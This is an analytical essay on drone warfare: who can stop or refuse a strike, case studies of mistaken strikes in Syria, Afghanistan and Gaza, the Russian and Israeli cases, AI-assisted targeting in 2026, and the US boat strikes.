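A strike on Karama, a Syrian farming town, in early March 2017 shows how this affected the people on the radio and in the chat room. At about four in the morning, a Predator was circling over houses where nobody seemed to be moving. A member of the cell typed that all civilians had fled, that anyone left was an enemy fighter, and that the cell wanted to "go Winchester", meaning use all the aircraft's weapons. According to a tip from allied ground forces, one building was an Islamic State training centre. The drone's sensors suggested that there was an enemy phone or radio somewhere in the neighbourhood but could not locate it.

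The team wanted to watch for a couple of hours, Philipps told Fresh Air. Instead, the cell ordered a self-defence strike, although the allied offensive it was preparing for was a week away. After a 500-pound bomb went through the roof, the analysts saw women and children stagger out. They counted 23 people dead or severely wounded and 30 lightly wounded, very likely civilians. The cell acknowledged the analysts' message and went on to the next target. This account comes from a former Air Force intelligence officer whose team was watching, so it does not show whether the crew who released the bomb had doubts.

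Some people objected to other strikes. Pilots over Syria sometimes refused to drop bombs because the targets were questionable and in crowded areas, the four officials said. Members of the cell sometimes refused to take part in strikes on people who did not seem to be fighting. Air Force analysts argued with the cell on a secure telephone known as the red line, and CIA officers complained to special operations leaders and to the Defense Department's inspector general.

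The pilots' refusals are important evidence that a person at the controls could decline a strike in this campaign, but the officials gave few details. The pilots may have been flying jets rather than drones. Some may only have withheld a particular shot, and another aircraft may have carried out the same strike soon afterward. The officials also did not describe any punishment.

The analysts had even less power, because they did not control a weapon that they could refuse to fire. According to the former intelligence officer, the Delta soldiers pressed them to report evidence that would legally justify a strike, such as a gun. If an analyst saw no such evidence, the cell asked for another analyst. A commander who replaces the analyst can get the strike without giving an order that somebody might refuse.

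Complaints seem to have changed little. The intelligence officer reported the Karama casualties to the campaign's operations centre and then telephoned its liaison officer, but never heard back. The CIA's complaint reached senior officers, but a former CIA officer said he saw no sign that they took it seriously. In November 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a four-star general to investigate a different strike, near the town of Baghuz in 2019. Philipps told Fresh Air that nobody had faced discipline for the civilian deaths.

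The military disputed much of this. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread pattern of reckless strikes. Townsend said he had taken civilian casualties seriously and blamed them on "the misfortunes of war". A special operations official confirmed that the cell had struck Karama on 8 March but said it had killed 16 fighters and no civilians. Local media had reported between seven and 14 dead. In 2019 the coalition had acknowledged that one man was wounded, a block from the building the intelligence officer described. Nobody outside the military has investigated the strike, and the video that could settle the question is classified.

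Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force master sergeant who had directed air strikes for special operations forces, published a fuller defence in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He wrote that every cell worked under a senior commander, and that a senior officer approved each strike or delegated that authority to a subordinate commander. Enlisted soldiers, he wrote, advised and directed but never had the final say. He argued that self-defence has no fixed range, since a column of gun trucks on its way to attack friendly troops is a threat even when it is miles away. He also cited a 2018 Pentagon review, which found that delegating target engagement authority "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties".

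Bryant argues persuasively that distance alone does not make a self-defence claim false. But the trucks in his example are on their way to attack, while at Karama the town was asleep and the cell was acting on a tip. The two accounts of who approved the strikes may both be right, because an officer could have held the authority on paper while the sergeant on shift made the decisions. The four officials saw the cell's practice at first hand, and a general description of the rules cannot rebut what they saw, but their accounts cannot establish how many of its strikes were bad. One former task force member told the Times that the vast majority killed only enemy fighters.

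Delegating strike approval to lower ranks cannot explain all of the rise in civilian casualties in Syria. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who helped write a 2018 Defense Department report on civilian harm, told the Times that the casualty rate there was ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. It had risen every year that Talon Anvil operated. The cell started in 2014, so the rise began before Townsend delegated anything. Lewis put more weight on the self-defence label, which made approval easier to get, and on commanders who did not stress the need to protect civilians.

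### Who watches, and what they can change

The secrecy around Talon Anvil failed because so many people could see its strikes. Philipps told Fresh Air that while the cell picked targets in Syria, the drone's crew might be in Nevada, the analysts in California, and the staff overseeing the whole air war in Qatar. All of them could watch the same video. The cell had up to a dozen such feeds on its walls. A viewer with the right connection could type in the chat room, use the red line or speak to the crew through the JTAC.

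Supervision of this kind can stop a strike. Before the cell began justifying strikes as self-defence, the commander with authority over its targets too often told it "no or wait", as Philipps put it, sometimes with a lawyer sitting alongside. This evidence is indirect but fairly strong, because the cell would have had little reason to look for a way around a supervisor who approved everything.

RAND describes how superiors first held a pilot back and then urged him on. On 8 June 2017, two American F-15E jets near al-Tanf in Syria found an armed Iranian-made drone circling over US special forces and their Syrian allies. The crews told the operations centre in Qatar and circled for about half an hour, waiting for guidance. They left to refuel, and when they came back one of the drone's missiles was gone. The troops below reported that a missile had landed near them without exploding. The self-defence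 rules for the mission allowed the pilots to fire without asking anybody, and one of them radioed that he intended to.

The centre replied that it was trying something other than a missile, probably electronic jamming. This worked for half an hour, until the drone turned back towards the troops. Two Russian fighters were now nearby, and the pilot decided to wait, because from that angle the Russians might have thought he was shooting at them. The centre then told him to "smoke it" if the drone turned towards the troops again. It did, and he shot it down. Supervisors had delayed a shot that the rules allowed, and the pilot had delayed it further on his own initiative. But the target carried no people, and the pilot and the centre broadly wanted the same thing, so the example is weaker evidence that a pilot could hold fire if he thought the target was a family.

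At Karama, by contrast, live supervision put pressure on the crew to fire. They learned from the chat that the cell wanted the aircraft to use all its weapons, and the people who wanted them to fire could see every minute they did not. An operator in that position knows what superiors expect without being threatened. Live video also makes it harder to withhold fire quietly. The pilot of an unwatched bomber can claim afterwards that cloud covered the target, but a Reaper pilot cannot tell that to a sergeant who is watching the same clear video.

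People watching live video also cannot stop a strike if they do not know it is coming. In March 2019, staff in Qatar were following a drone's high-definition video of Islamic State's last camp, near Baghuz. They could see women, children and wounded people sheltering by the river. An American F-15 flew into view and bombed them, then returned and bombed the survivors. About 80 people died. The staff had the rank to ask questions, but they had to search to learn that the special operations force had ordered the strike.

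The people being supervised can also limit what live video shows. A former task force member and the former intelligence officer told the Times that Talon Anvil began pointing drone cameras away from the target just before impact. Another Air Force officer, who reviewed dozens of strikes, often saw the picture jerk aside at that moment and came to believe this was deliberate. If the accusation is true, some sensor operators presumably did this on instruction, and Talon Anvil's superiors would then have had to rely on the cell's own count of the dead. According to Philipps, the units that authorised strikes in many cases also assessed the casualties.

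### Shifts, rotation and replacement

Reaper crews change at least every eight hours, so a pilot who works one shift a day sees at most a third of surveillance that lasts for days. The pilot who is cleared to fire may have arrived an hour earlier and been told by the previous crew, the analysts and the customer that the man on the screen is a bomb-maker. To object, that pilot has to doubt a conclusion that others drew from events the pilot never saw.

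Handovers can also help a reluctant operator. Crew members who would rather not fire may be able to wait for the next crew, avoiding a confrontation and any mark on their records. But the target then passes to people who have not yet had any reason to doubt it. A supervisor can remove an objector just as quietly by changing shifts early.

Commanders also rotated. Talon Anvil worked in three shifts, and its members stayed for about four months, according to the Times, or three, according to Philipps on the radio. Some of his sources said they could tell when new people had arrived, because bad strikes came in clusters while the newcomers learned the job. The drone crews and analysts stayed in their own units, so a pilot with years of experience might take targets from a commando who had started that week. The pilot's experience provided a better basis for objecting, but it didn't give the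 pilot any more authority.

People could be removed for being too aggressive as well as for objecting. A senior official with direct knowledge of the task force told the Times that it had removed members who showed poor judgement in self-defence strikes, though he said this was rare. In the published accounts, these removals came after the strikes, whereas the cell could ask for a new analyst before a strike.

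One person may also have to watch several aircraft at once. In Talon Anvil, each drone had its own crew, but the commanders followed up to a dozen feeds from a single room. The crew therefore usually knew its target much better than the sergeant who approved the strike. Giving each crew several drones would take away that advantage, because a pilot who had just switched from another screen would know about as little about the target as the sergeant and have less reason to overrule him.

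### Small-drone units in Russia and Ukraine

Small-drone operations in Ukraine developed under a much looser system. Volunteers and informal detachments flew many of the drones, often with equipment they had bought or built themselves. Stepanenko (2024) argued in *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* that this independence had given operators on both sides an advantage. A team that reports to a nearby command post rather than a distant headquarters can change its target or methods within the hour.

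A team's freedom to decide how to fight does not imply that it may refuse to fight. The officer who watches its video in the command post may also control its food, shelter and next posting. Independence also makes it harder to assign responsibility. In the drone attacks on civilians in Kherson, for instance, a loosely supervised operator could have chosen the victim or received an order to attack.

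In August 2024 the Russian defence ministry began to bring these units under a new central branch. Stepanenko thought the ministry was probably also breaking up informal detachments to find more men for assaults. A Russian drone operator who was removed from his post could therefore be transferred to the infantry, with a high chance of death.

The best-known case is that of Dmitry Lysakovsky and Sergey Gritsai, volunteers with the call signs "Goodwin" and "Ernest" who had openly criticised their commanders. According to Mediazona's *They want to zero us all out* (2024), which spells Lysakovsky's name "Lysakov", they died in mid-September 2024, shortly after recording a video in which they said that their drone unit had been disbanded and its skilled operators sent to fight as infantry. Their deaths caused an outcry among Russian supporters of the war and, Kyiv Post reported, led to an internal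 investigation.

In the video, which Kyiv Independent quoted, one of the two men said that the command had destroyed the unit "so that we'd stop receiving actual front line information". They flew reconnaissance drones, and by their account their offence was accurately reporting what they saw. People sometimes describe them as drone operators who disobeyed, but neither claimed to have refused a strike.

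Even the motive of revenge is uncertain. The ministry's need for assault troops would explain the transfer without any quarrel. Roman Alyokhin, a Russian military commentator, offered another explanation for such transfers, that commanders were using up their best operators before the new drone centre could take them. The men could know about their dispute with the regiment's commander, but not necessarily his reasons. It seems reasonably certain that they criticised him, that he or his superiors sent them into an assault, and that they died in it.

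Other Russian cases are similar but rest on thinner evidence. A soldier in a drone unit of the 33rd Motor Rifle Regiment told Mediazona's sources on video that he had given his superiors 90,000 roubles for drones that never came. When he would not pay more, they made him a machine gunner and sent him to the front, though he later got his post and money back. UNN's *No return from there* repeats a claim by ATESH, a partisan group that works against the Russian army, that one airborne regiment moved drone operators to the infantry for refusing to fetch crashed drones from the battlefield, and that three of them died. This case is the closest of these to a refused order, but the order was to walk into a combat zone, and the only source is a party to the war.

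Commanders who send trained operators into an assault lose people they cannot easily replace, whereas a Reaper squadron has another crew due in a few hours. The difficulty of replacing skilled operators should protect them, but in these cases it did not protect them enough. Any operator who saw the video could infer that annoying a commander for any reason, including by refusing to attack, might get them sent into an assault.

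### The Israeli reservists

On 10 April 2025, Israeli newspapers carried a full-page letter from about 1,000 reserve and retired aircrew. They demanded the return of the hostages held in Gaza, even if that meant ending the war at once, and wrote that the fighting mainly served political and personal interests. The head of the air force, backed by the chief of staff, decided that any active reservist who had signed could no longer serve, according to AFP's *Israel military says air force to fire pilots* (2025).

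This was punishment for dissent. The signatories had not refused a strike, and as *Amid discontent over Gaza, more Israelis back hostage deal* (Krämer, 2025) notes, their letter did not call on anybody to refuse service. Some air force reservists had threatened to do so in July 2023, in protest at the government's plans for the courts. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu blurred the distinction between dissent and refusal when he said of the 2025 letter that "refusal is refusal", even in euphemistic language. The military gave a different reason for the punishment. An official told the Associated Press that reservists could not exploit their status by fighting in a war while calling for it to stop, and described doing so as a breach of trust between commanders and subordinates (*Israel's military says air force reservists who condemned Gaza war*, 2025).

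The reports do not single out drone operators, and most of the signatories had already left active service, so the dismissals cannot have removed many crews from the air force. Ynet's *Air Force reservists who signed letter against continuing war to be removed* reports that several dozen active reservists took their names off the letter after talking to their commanding officers. The commanders had time to change these reservists' minds, or at least to get them to withdraw their signatures. They would not have time to do this if someone refused an order mid-mission. An airman who has seen colleagues dismissed over a letter also has reason to expect a harsher punishment for refusing to fire.

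### Faster targets in 2026

*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System generated and ranked targets in the early 2026 war between the United States and Iran at a pace that would have been inconceivable five years earlier. Palantir built the system, which ran Anthropic's AI model Claude. People still approved the strikes, but Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight and also work at machine speed. He wants governments to decide now which judgements must stay with people, and to use the same technology to improve oversight.

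Part of his argument concerns whether a force should carry out a lawful strike, a question that software can easily leave out. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. The policy adviser's answer may depend on an ally's reaction or a village's goodwill, and no fixed rule determines it. Operators' doubts are often about whether a strike should go ahead too, and they take time to form and explain.

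In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Witnesses at a hearing in September told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions for defence officials about how the department uses AI in targeting and what protects civilians when it does.

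The witnesses are worried because more proposed targets leave less time to review each one. A staff with an hour to review ten targets can spend six minutes on each. If software proposes a hundred and the commander still wants them reviewed within the hour, the staff has 36 seconds for each.

AI targeting software puts pressure on crews to decide faster because it has the next target ready, although a commander with a hundred good targets could still let a crew watch each one all afternoon. Talon Anvil shortened the wait in 2017 without such software by calling its strikes self-defence. With AI supplying targets, a sensor operator who asks to watch a courtyard for another twenty minutes delays work on the next target. She may also be questioning a ranking whose reasons neither she nor the joint terminal attack controller (JTAC) can look up before the aircraft has to turn in to attack.

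## What investigations of mistaken strikes show about who could have stopped them

After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can replay the video, read the messages and question everyone who took part. Hardly anyone does this for an ordinary strike, so inquiries into mistakes provide the most detailed evidence of who had doubts during a mission and what happened to those doubts. We can also use them to test the assumption that fewer civilians would die if operators had more freedom to refuse.

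More freedom to refuse orders would help an operator who wanted to stop a strike but could not, though not one who was eager to fire or never heard about a colleague's doubts. Four strikes have produced enough evidence to distinguish these situations, at least partly.

| Strike | Killed | Who approved it | Who fired | Known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, 21 February 2010 | 15 or 16 by the US count, 23 according to village elders | A US Army captain on the ground | Helicopter crews | Reprimands for four officers, admonishments for two |
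| Sangin, Afghanistan, 6 April 2011 | Two US servicemen | US Marines at a patrol base | A Predator crew | None reported |
| Kabul, Afghanistan, 29 August 2021 | Ten civilians | A US strike cell in Qatar | A Reaper crew | None |
| Gaza, 1 April 2024 | Seven aid workers | An Israeli reserve colonel | A drone crew | Dismissal of two officers, reprimands for three commanders |

### Uruzgan: a drone crew that wanted a strike

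At about three in the morning, US Special Forces soldiers and some 30 Afghan troops and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed moving vehicles. The people inside were shopkeepers, students, patients and families from three mountain villages, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, a condensed reprint of David Cloud's reconstruction for the Los Angeles Times. They were travelling together because the road ran through Taliban territory.

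A Predator crew in Nevada began following the vehicles at about ten past five and watched them for more than three and a half hours. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) analyses the transcript of the crew's conversation and describes it as part of the only public record of a drone crew in a live operation. The transcript shows that the soldiers' JTAC had made up his mind before the Predator arrived. He told the gunship that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to "work on trying to get enough to engage".

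The Predator crew were soon just as certain. When they could not find any weapons, the pilot decided the men were hiding them under their clothes. The travellers stopped to pray at dawn, and the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. After what looked like a scuffle beside one vehicle, the pilot reported possible human shields. When the vehicles turned west, away from the soldiers, the sensor operator said the road was forcing them that way. The crew later considered that the convoy might be leaving, but they kept looking for a turning that would let it attack Khod from the side.

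Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, repeatedly found confirmation bias in the US military's own assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. Soldiers had mistaken rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters, and men on motorcycles for an attack formation.

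Holder puts more weight on what the rules encouraged the crew to look for. To justify a strike in self-defence, the Americans needed evidence of weapons, of adult men rather than women and children, and of hostile movement. Under the rules, an imminent threat also did not have to be "immediate or instantaneous", so a convoy driving away could still count as one while it might turn back. Holder thinks everyone worked on meeting these requirements without asking who the travellers were, though he does not accuse the crew of lying.

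Each explanation fits part of the transcript. No rule made prayer a ground for attack, so the crew's reaction to it is better evidence of bias. Their treatment of the children fits Holder's account better, because the children's presence made approval harder to get and the crew kept finding ways to minimize it.

Analysts at Hurlburt Field in Florida were watching the same video. At 5:36 they reported at least one child near a vehicle, and soon afterwards they reported two. The sensor operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the analysts were quick to report children but slow to report rifles, and then told the JTAC that there were two "possible" children. Two hours later, the JTAC asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator estimated their age at about twelve without consulting the analysts, who then agreed that the children were adolescents. The JTAC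 replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. According to the village elders, the dead included two boys aged three and four.

The analysts' other objection never reached the JTAC. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory based on the US Army's inquiry, reports that the lead analyst concluded at about ten past seven that the convoy was leaving the area. She typed this to the Predator's mission intelligence coordinator, who answered that it was too soon to tell. She then wrote that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", meaning too far from the American and Afghan troops to be circling round them. He replied that jets had frightened the convoy earlier. The analysts had no radio link to the JTAC, so they could not tell him this themselves or call an abort.

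The pilot later defended his decision to the investigators as the "most conservative call", by which he meant the one that kept the soldiers on the ground safest. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had understood "conservative" to mean holding fire. The pilot's explanation is plausible, and it shows why an operator's conscience may favour a strike. He knew the soldiers at Khod were in danger, and he believed the travellers were the threat.

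The analysts also made mistakes. During the prayer stop, both they and the crew identified two weapons when there were none. With a radio, the analysts could have passed on that error as well as their doubts.

A second set of objections came from the special operations headquarters in Kandahar. Its lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, came to the operations room shortly after eight, asked how far the convoy was from the troops, and was told 12.8 kilometres (8 miles). He advised that there were not enough grounds for an air strike, partly because he saw no sign of hostile intent and partly because of the reported children. He suggested a show of force instead. The headquarters' commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, agreed to a plan for Apache helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

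Petit had just come under pressure in the opposite direction. Colonel Gus Benton, his superior at Bagram, had been watching the Predator's video and telephoned him at 8:20. Benton gave no direct order, but Petit understood he wanted a strike. Benton wrongly believed the convoy was still approaching Khod. He had not looked at a map, and he had missed an icon on the video that showed which way the vehicles were heading. In this case, a senior officer's live supervision added urgency because he had misjudged the convoy's direction.

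The ground force commander, an Army captain at Khod, knew nothing about the plan to stop and search the vehicles. He had the authority to strike, and he thought the convoy could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, though the lieutenant leading the helicopters thought it would take at least a couple of hours. His satellite phone was probably switched off to save the battery. To contact him, Kandahar would have had to type a message to the Predator crew, who would have radioed it to the JTAC. He told the investigators he had reported his decision to Kandahar before the attack, but they could not check this because the transcripts they had ended at 6:50. Kandahar's day battle captain, the officer running the operations room, said he would have stopped the strike if he had known about it.

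At about a quarter to nine, two Kiowa helicopters attacked. The Predator did not fire, and the helicopter crews had never seen its video. They believed that American troops were already under fire, because the ground commander's precautionary request for aircraft had turned into a report of a live battle as it passed between headquarters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the helicopter crew stopped firing after noticing brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women and children. That decision may have saved some of the twelve wounded people who survived.

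U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports the conclusions of Major General Timothy McHale's inquiry. He found that the drone crew had ignored or played down information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that the headquarters had failed to give the ground commander the evidence he needed. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and US forces, reprimanded four officers, including battalion and brigade leaders, and admonished two junior officers. He left the drone crew to a separate Air Force investigation. Nobody faced a court-martial, and Holder reports that McHale found no breach of the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement.

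The Predator crew could have helped the travellers without disobeying anyone, by passing on the lead analyst's messages. McHale believed that the assessments they held back could have prevented the strike. That is plausible but uncertain, because the ground commander had other reasons to expect an attack, including intercepted calls and reports that women and children were leaving nearby villages.

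A stronger right to refuse would have made no difference with this crew, because it would only have let them block the strike, and they did not want to. More freedom to fire might have made matters worse. The sensor operator called the convoy a "sweet target", and before the attack the crew planned how to use their one remaining missile on anyone who ran from the wreckage. The pilot told the sensor operator to follow whoever offered the best shot.

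### Sangin: an analyst's doubts that never reached the pilot

The Sangin strike killed Marine Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast. They were the first US troops known to have been killed in an American drone attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*, which drew on a 381-page Pentagon report and interviews.

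Smith and Rast's platoon was searching a road for bombs when it reported gunfire at 8:20 a.m. A Predator was overhead within seven minutes. Smith, Rast and several others had gone more than 200 yards west of the road because walls blocked the positions they were supposed to take. Their lieutenant, Christopher Huff, thought they were within 50 yards of the road and told the patrol base so.

At 8:41 the pilot in Nevada saw three figures lying in a poppy field. At first he urged caution and said they might be animals. Then he saw muzzle flashes and became sure they were the enemy. Thirty-one seconds after he reported the flashes, Marines at the patrol base 12 miles away told him to prepare to strike if he could confirm the men were hostile. They authorised the missile at 8:49.

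An analyst at an Air National Guard base in Indiana was watching the same video. He typed that the three were friendly and were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. Almost at once he wrote that he could not tell whether they were friendly, but he remained certain about the direction of fire. His messages went to a trainee in California, who was working under the mission intelligence coordinator. The trainee and the coordinator both thought the men were shooting east. The trainee asked the analyst to check again and told the drone crew nothing. While they argued by text, the analyst could not hear the radio traffic, from which he would have learned that a strike was imminent.

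The battalion directing the strike had recently changed its procedures to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from such analysts, because a slow response to an ambush can also kill Marines. The analysts told investigators that their training discouraged them from intervening when American troops were in danger unless they saw women and children or a possible war crime. Colonel Randy Newman, who led the investigation, still thought they should have pressed their concerns harder.

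The pilot would probably have hesitated if he had known about the disagreement, since he had already held back once over the possible animals. When he watched the recording afterwards, he was stunned to see the flashes pointing away from the road, and he could not explain how he had seen the opposite while flying. He was free to withhold the shot but had no reason to, because he did not have the line of text about the disagreement that somebody in California had on a screen.

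Newman put much of the blame on Huff, who could have called off the strike until the missile left the aircraft. Huff told investigators that the insurgents' fire had mostly died down and he felt he had the situation under control, but he did not cancel the attack. He warned his men to take cover. One of them found the target building on a map during the missile's last 17 seconds of flight and shouted that it was the wrong one. By then, someone would have had to relay a correction from the field to the patrol base and on to Nevada before the crew could try to steer the missile away. Newman concluded that "miscommunications" had caused the deaths and that nobody had been culpably negligent.

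### Kabul: eight hours of watching the wrong car

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport during the US evacuation. Three days later, a newly formed strike cell in Qatar was looking for the next bomber. Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. *People's Lives Are in Your Hands* (Jones, 2021) recounts what followed, based largely on the explanation General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, gave to reporters.

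Just before nine in the morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the cell associated with Islamic State. For the next eight hours, with as many as six Reapers over the city, the cell watched the driver collect passengers and load large containers, which in fact held water. At 4:51 in the afternoon, the car was about two miles from the airport, closer than it had been all day. The cell ordered a strike, and two minutes later a missile hit the parked car. It killed the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

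The Intercept's *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare* describes the drone operators as the people who condemned Ahmadi, but according to McKenzie, the cell chose the target and ordered the attack. The public evidence does not establish whether the Reaper crew was willing or reluctant to carry out the order.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and announced his findings in November 2021. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. He said the video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer could easily have missed the child at the time. CNN had reported in September that the CIA warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, seconds before the missile struck.

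A crew member who had noticed the child could have spoken up or withheld the shot under the existing rules. More freedom to refuse would therefore have helped only if someone on the crew saw the child, or doubted the story about the car, and was afraid to act. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that this happened. More time might have helped. A civilian drone pilot told Jones that eight hours is a short time to watch a target, since crews watch some for weeks or months. But the people in Qatar feared that another bomb was minutes from the airport gates, and an operator who asked for one more day would have been asking them to accept that risk.

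Khan found that in more than half of the cases in which the military accepted that a strike in Iraq or Syria had probably harmed civilians, one or two civilians had died after entering the target area while the weapon was on its way. Officers often called such deaths unavoidable, but Khan thought that a wider camera view or a second drone could have prevented many of them. Even operators who are free to divert the missile cannot do so to spare these people until they see them.

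McKenzie took full responsibility for the strike, but the military punished nobody. Ahmadi's brother Emal told reporters that an apology was not enough and that whoever did it should be punished.

### Gaza: the World Central Kitchen convoy

Late on 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone hit three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, a charity that was delivering food in Gaza, one after another in about four minutes. Survivors of the first explosion moved to another car, and the drone then hit that one too. The seven dead were three Britons, an Australian, a Pole, a dual citizen of the United States and Canada, and a Palestinian.

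The Israeli military released the findings of its inquiry four days after the strike. The charity had agreed its movements with the military, but the details had not reached the people directing the drone. Earlier on the evening of the strike, soldiers watching the drone's video had seen an armed man on one of the aid trucks and decided that Hamas had joined the convoy. When the charity's cars left a warehouse, somebody mistook a passenger's bag for a gun. The charity had put its logo on the cars' roofs, but the drone's camera could not show it in the dark.

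Israeli rules required more than one reason to identify a person as a target. According to the Associated Press, the inquiry found that a colonel had approved the strikes based on one major's observation that someone in the convoy was armed. The military dismissed both officers from their posts and reprimanded three senior commanders. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces who reviewed the case for his government, concluded that Israeli controls had failed and that the presence of local armed guards had probably added to the confusion.

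The crew had more opportunities to stop here than in Kabul. After each of the first two missiles, they could have withheld the next one. They could see people leaving a damaged car, and an objector could have cited the military's own procedures, which the attack broke. If one of the operators had doubts and felt unable to voice them, greater protection for refusal could have saved the people in the last car. But the Israeli military published its findings without a transcript of the crew's conversation, and it did not report that anyone had objected. The crew may have obeyed against their judgement, but the known facts fit at least as well with their believing that they were chasing gunmen from one car to the next.

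### Why inquiries miss the strikes that operators stopped

None of these four inquiries found a clear example of an operator who tried to stop a strike and failed. This does not show that such operators are rare, or that operators seldom stop strikes. Investigators begin work after a strike has gone wrong, so they never examine strikes that somebody stopped in time.

Investigations of mistaken strikes can't show how often drone crews catch such mistakes without a count of the strikes that crews stopped. Suppose commanders mistakenly ask crews to attack civilians 100 times, and the crews notice the mistake and withhold fire in 80 cases. Investigators will examine the other 20, in all of which the crew fired, so a reader of their reports might think crews never catch such mistakes. A force whose crews caught only one of 21 mistaken requests would also produce 20 reports.

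The same gap makes it hard to see the harm that restraint can cause. An operator may withhold fire from a real bomber who then kills people at a checkpoint. An inquiry into that attack would probably focus on the guards and the intelligence services, not on the drone crew that had let the man go hours earlier. To learn whether giving operators more freedom saves lives on balance, researchers would have to count those deaths too.

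Investigators also review warnings already knowing the outcome of the strike. The lead analyst's messages about the Uruzgan convoy stand out because she was right. If an analyst had sent the same warning about a convoy of real fighters, it would have caused a delay that everybody soon forgot. A pilot who has seen several such false alarms has some reason to discount the next warning. The inquiries do not establish how often analysts' doubts are justified.

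The military usually investigates itself, mostly in much less depth than at Uruzgan. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Officers judged 216 of the reports credible and recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 per cent of those. They interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. In many cases the command that approved a strike also assessed it, as happened with Talon Anvil. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, replied that an honest mistake made on the best available information is not in itself a reason for discipline.

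His principle is reasonable, but someone still has to establish that the mistake was honest and that the information was the best available. An officer examining a strike that his own headquarters approved has little incentive to ask whether a sergeant objected to it. McHale's inquiry shows that a military investigator can criticize his own side harshly. But Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* reports that the special operations headquarters in Afghanistan at first refused to report probable civilian deaths, although the Predator's video had shown women and children at the scene. A surgeon treating the survivors reported them up the chain of command about 12 hours later.

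Who the victims are affects how much anyone finds out about a strike. Two of the four strikes killed Americans or other Westerners. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the Kabul strike "righteous", and journalists had gathered evidence about it before the Pentagon admitted its mistake. When a strike kills a family in a remote village, there may be only a short assessment based on a few seconds of video, or no assessment.

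Records of near misses would fill part of this gap. Civil aviation authorities collect pilots' reports of near collisions as well as wreckage from actual ones. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) found that nobody in the department was responsible for studying civilian casualties as a whole. The study also set up a page on a classified network for lessons from incidents and "near-incidents", which seems to have had a similar purpose. For strikes that operators stopped, the public has little except the crews' recollections. An operator who held fire because a man looked more like a farmer than a fighter may never have learned which he was, since investigators do not visit sites that were not struck.

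## Campaigns in which the orders themselves are called unlawful

The commanders at Uruzgan and Kabul believed they were attacking fighters. In two other campaigns, critics say the orders themselves are unlawful. The United States has openly attacked boats that it says carry drugs, and many lawyers argue that it would be unlawful to target the people on board even if they were all smugglers. Russian drone units have attacked civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, and UN investigators concluded that the attacks were deliberate and carried out under a centralised command. Russia denies targeting civilians. An operator in either campaign could identify the target correctly and still be taking part in a crime.

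### The boat strikes and who directed them

On 2 September 2025 US forces destroyed a small boat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people on it. They have since attacked boats across the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, in what the Defense Department calls Operation Southern Spear. A strike that killed six people on 30 November 2026 was the 73rd the military had disclosed. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) gives two death tolls for the campaign, at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from the news agency UPI.

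In *Killing Spree*, a study for the human rights group WOLA, Isacson and Walsh (2026) compiled the official announcements up to 14 July 2026. Of the 224 people reported aboard the boats, 28 survived the first explosion. Rescuers recovered three of them, US forces killed two in a follow-up strike, and nobody found the other 23. After an attack on 30 December 2025, eight people jumped into the sea, and almost two days passed before a Coast Guard plane headed for the site.

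In each announcement, the military names the official who directed the attack. Of the 63 attacks up to July, it attributed 19 to President Trump, 14 to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and 30 to General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, which runs US operations in the region. In the war against Islamic State, by contrast, the power to approve strikes moved down to colonels. The announcements do not prove that the president examined each boat, since an officer far below him may have approved the particular target. But a crew can learn from them whom it would be defying. Nobody in the chain of command can overrule the president, whereas a pilot who distrusted a sergeant at Talon Anvil could hope that a general would overrule the sergeant.

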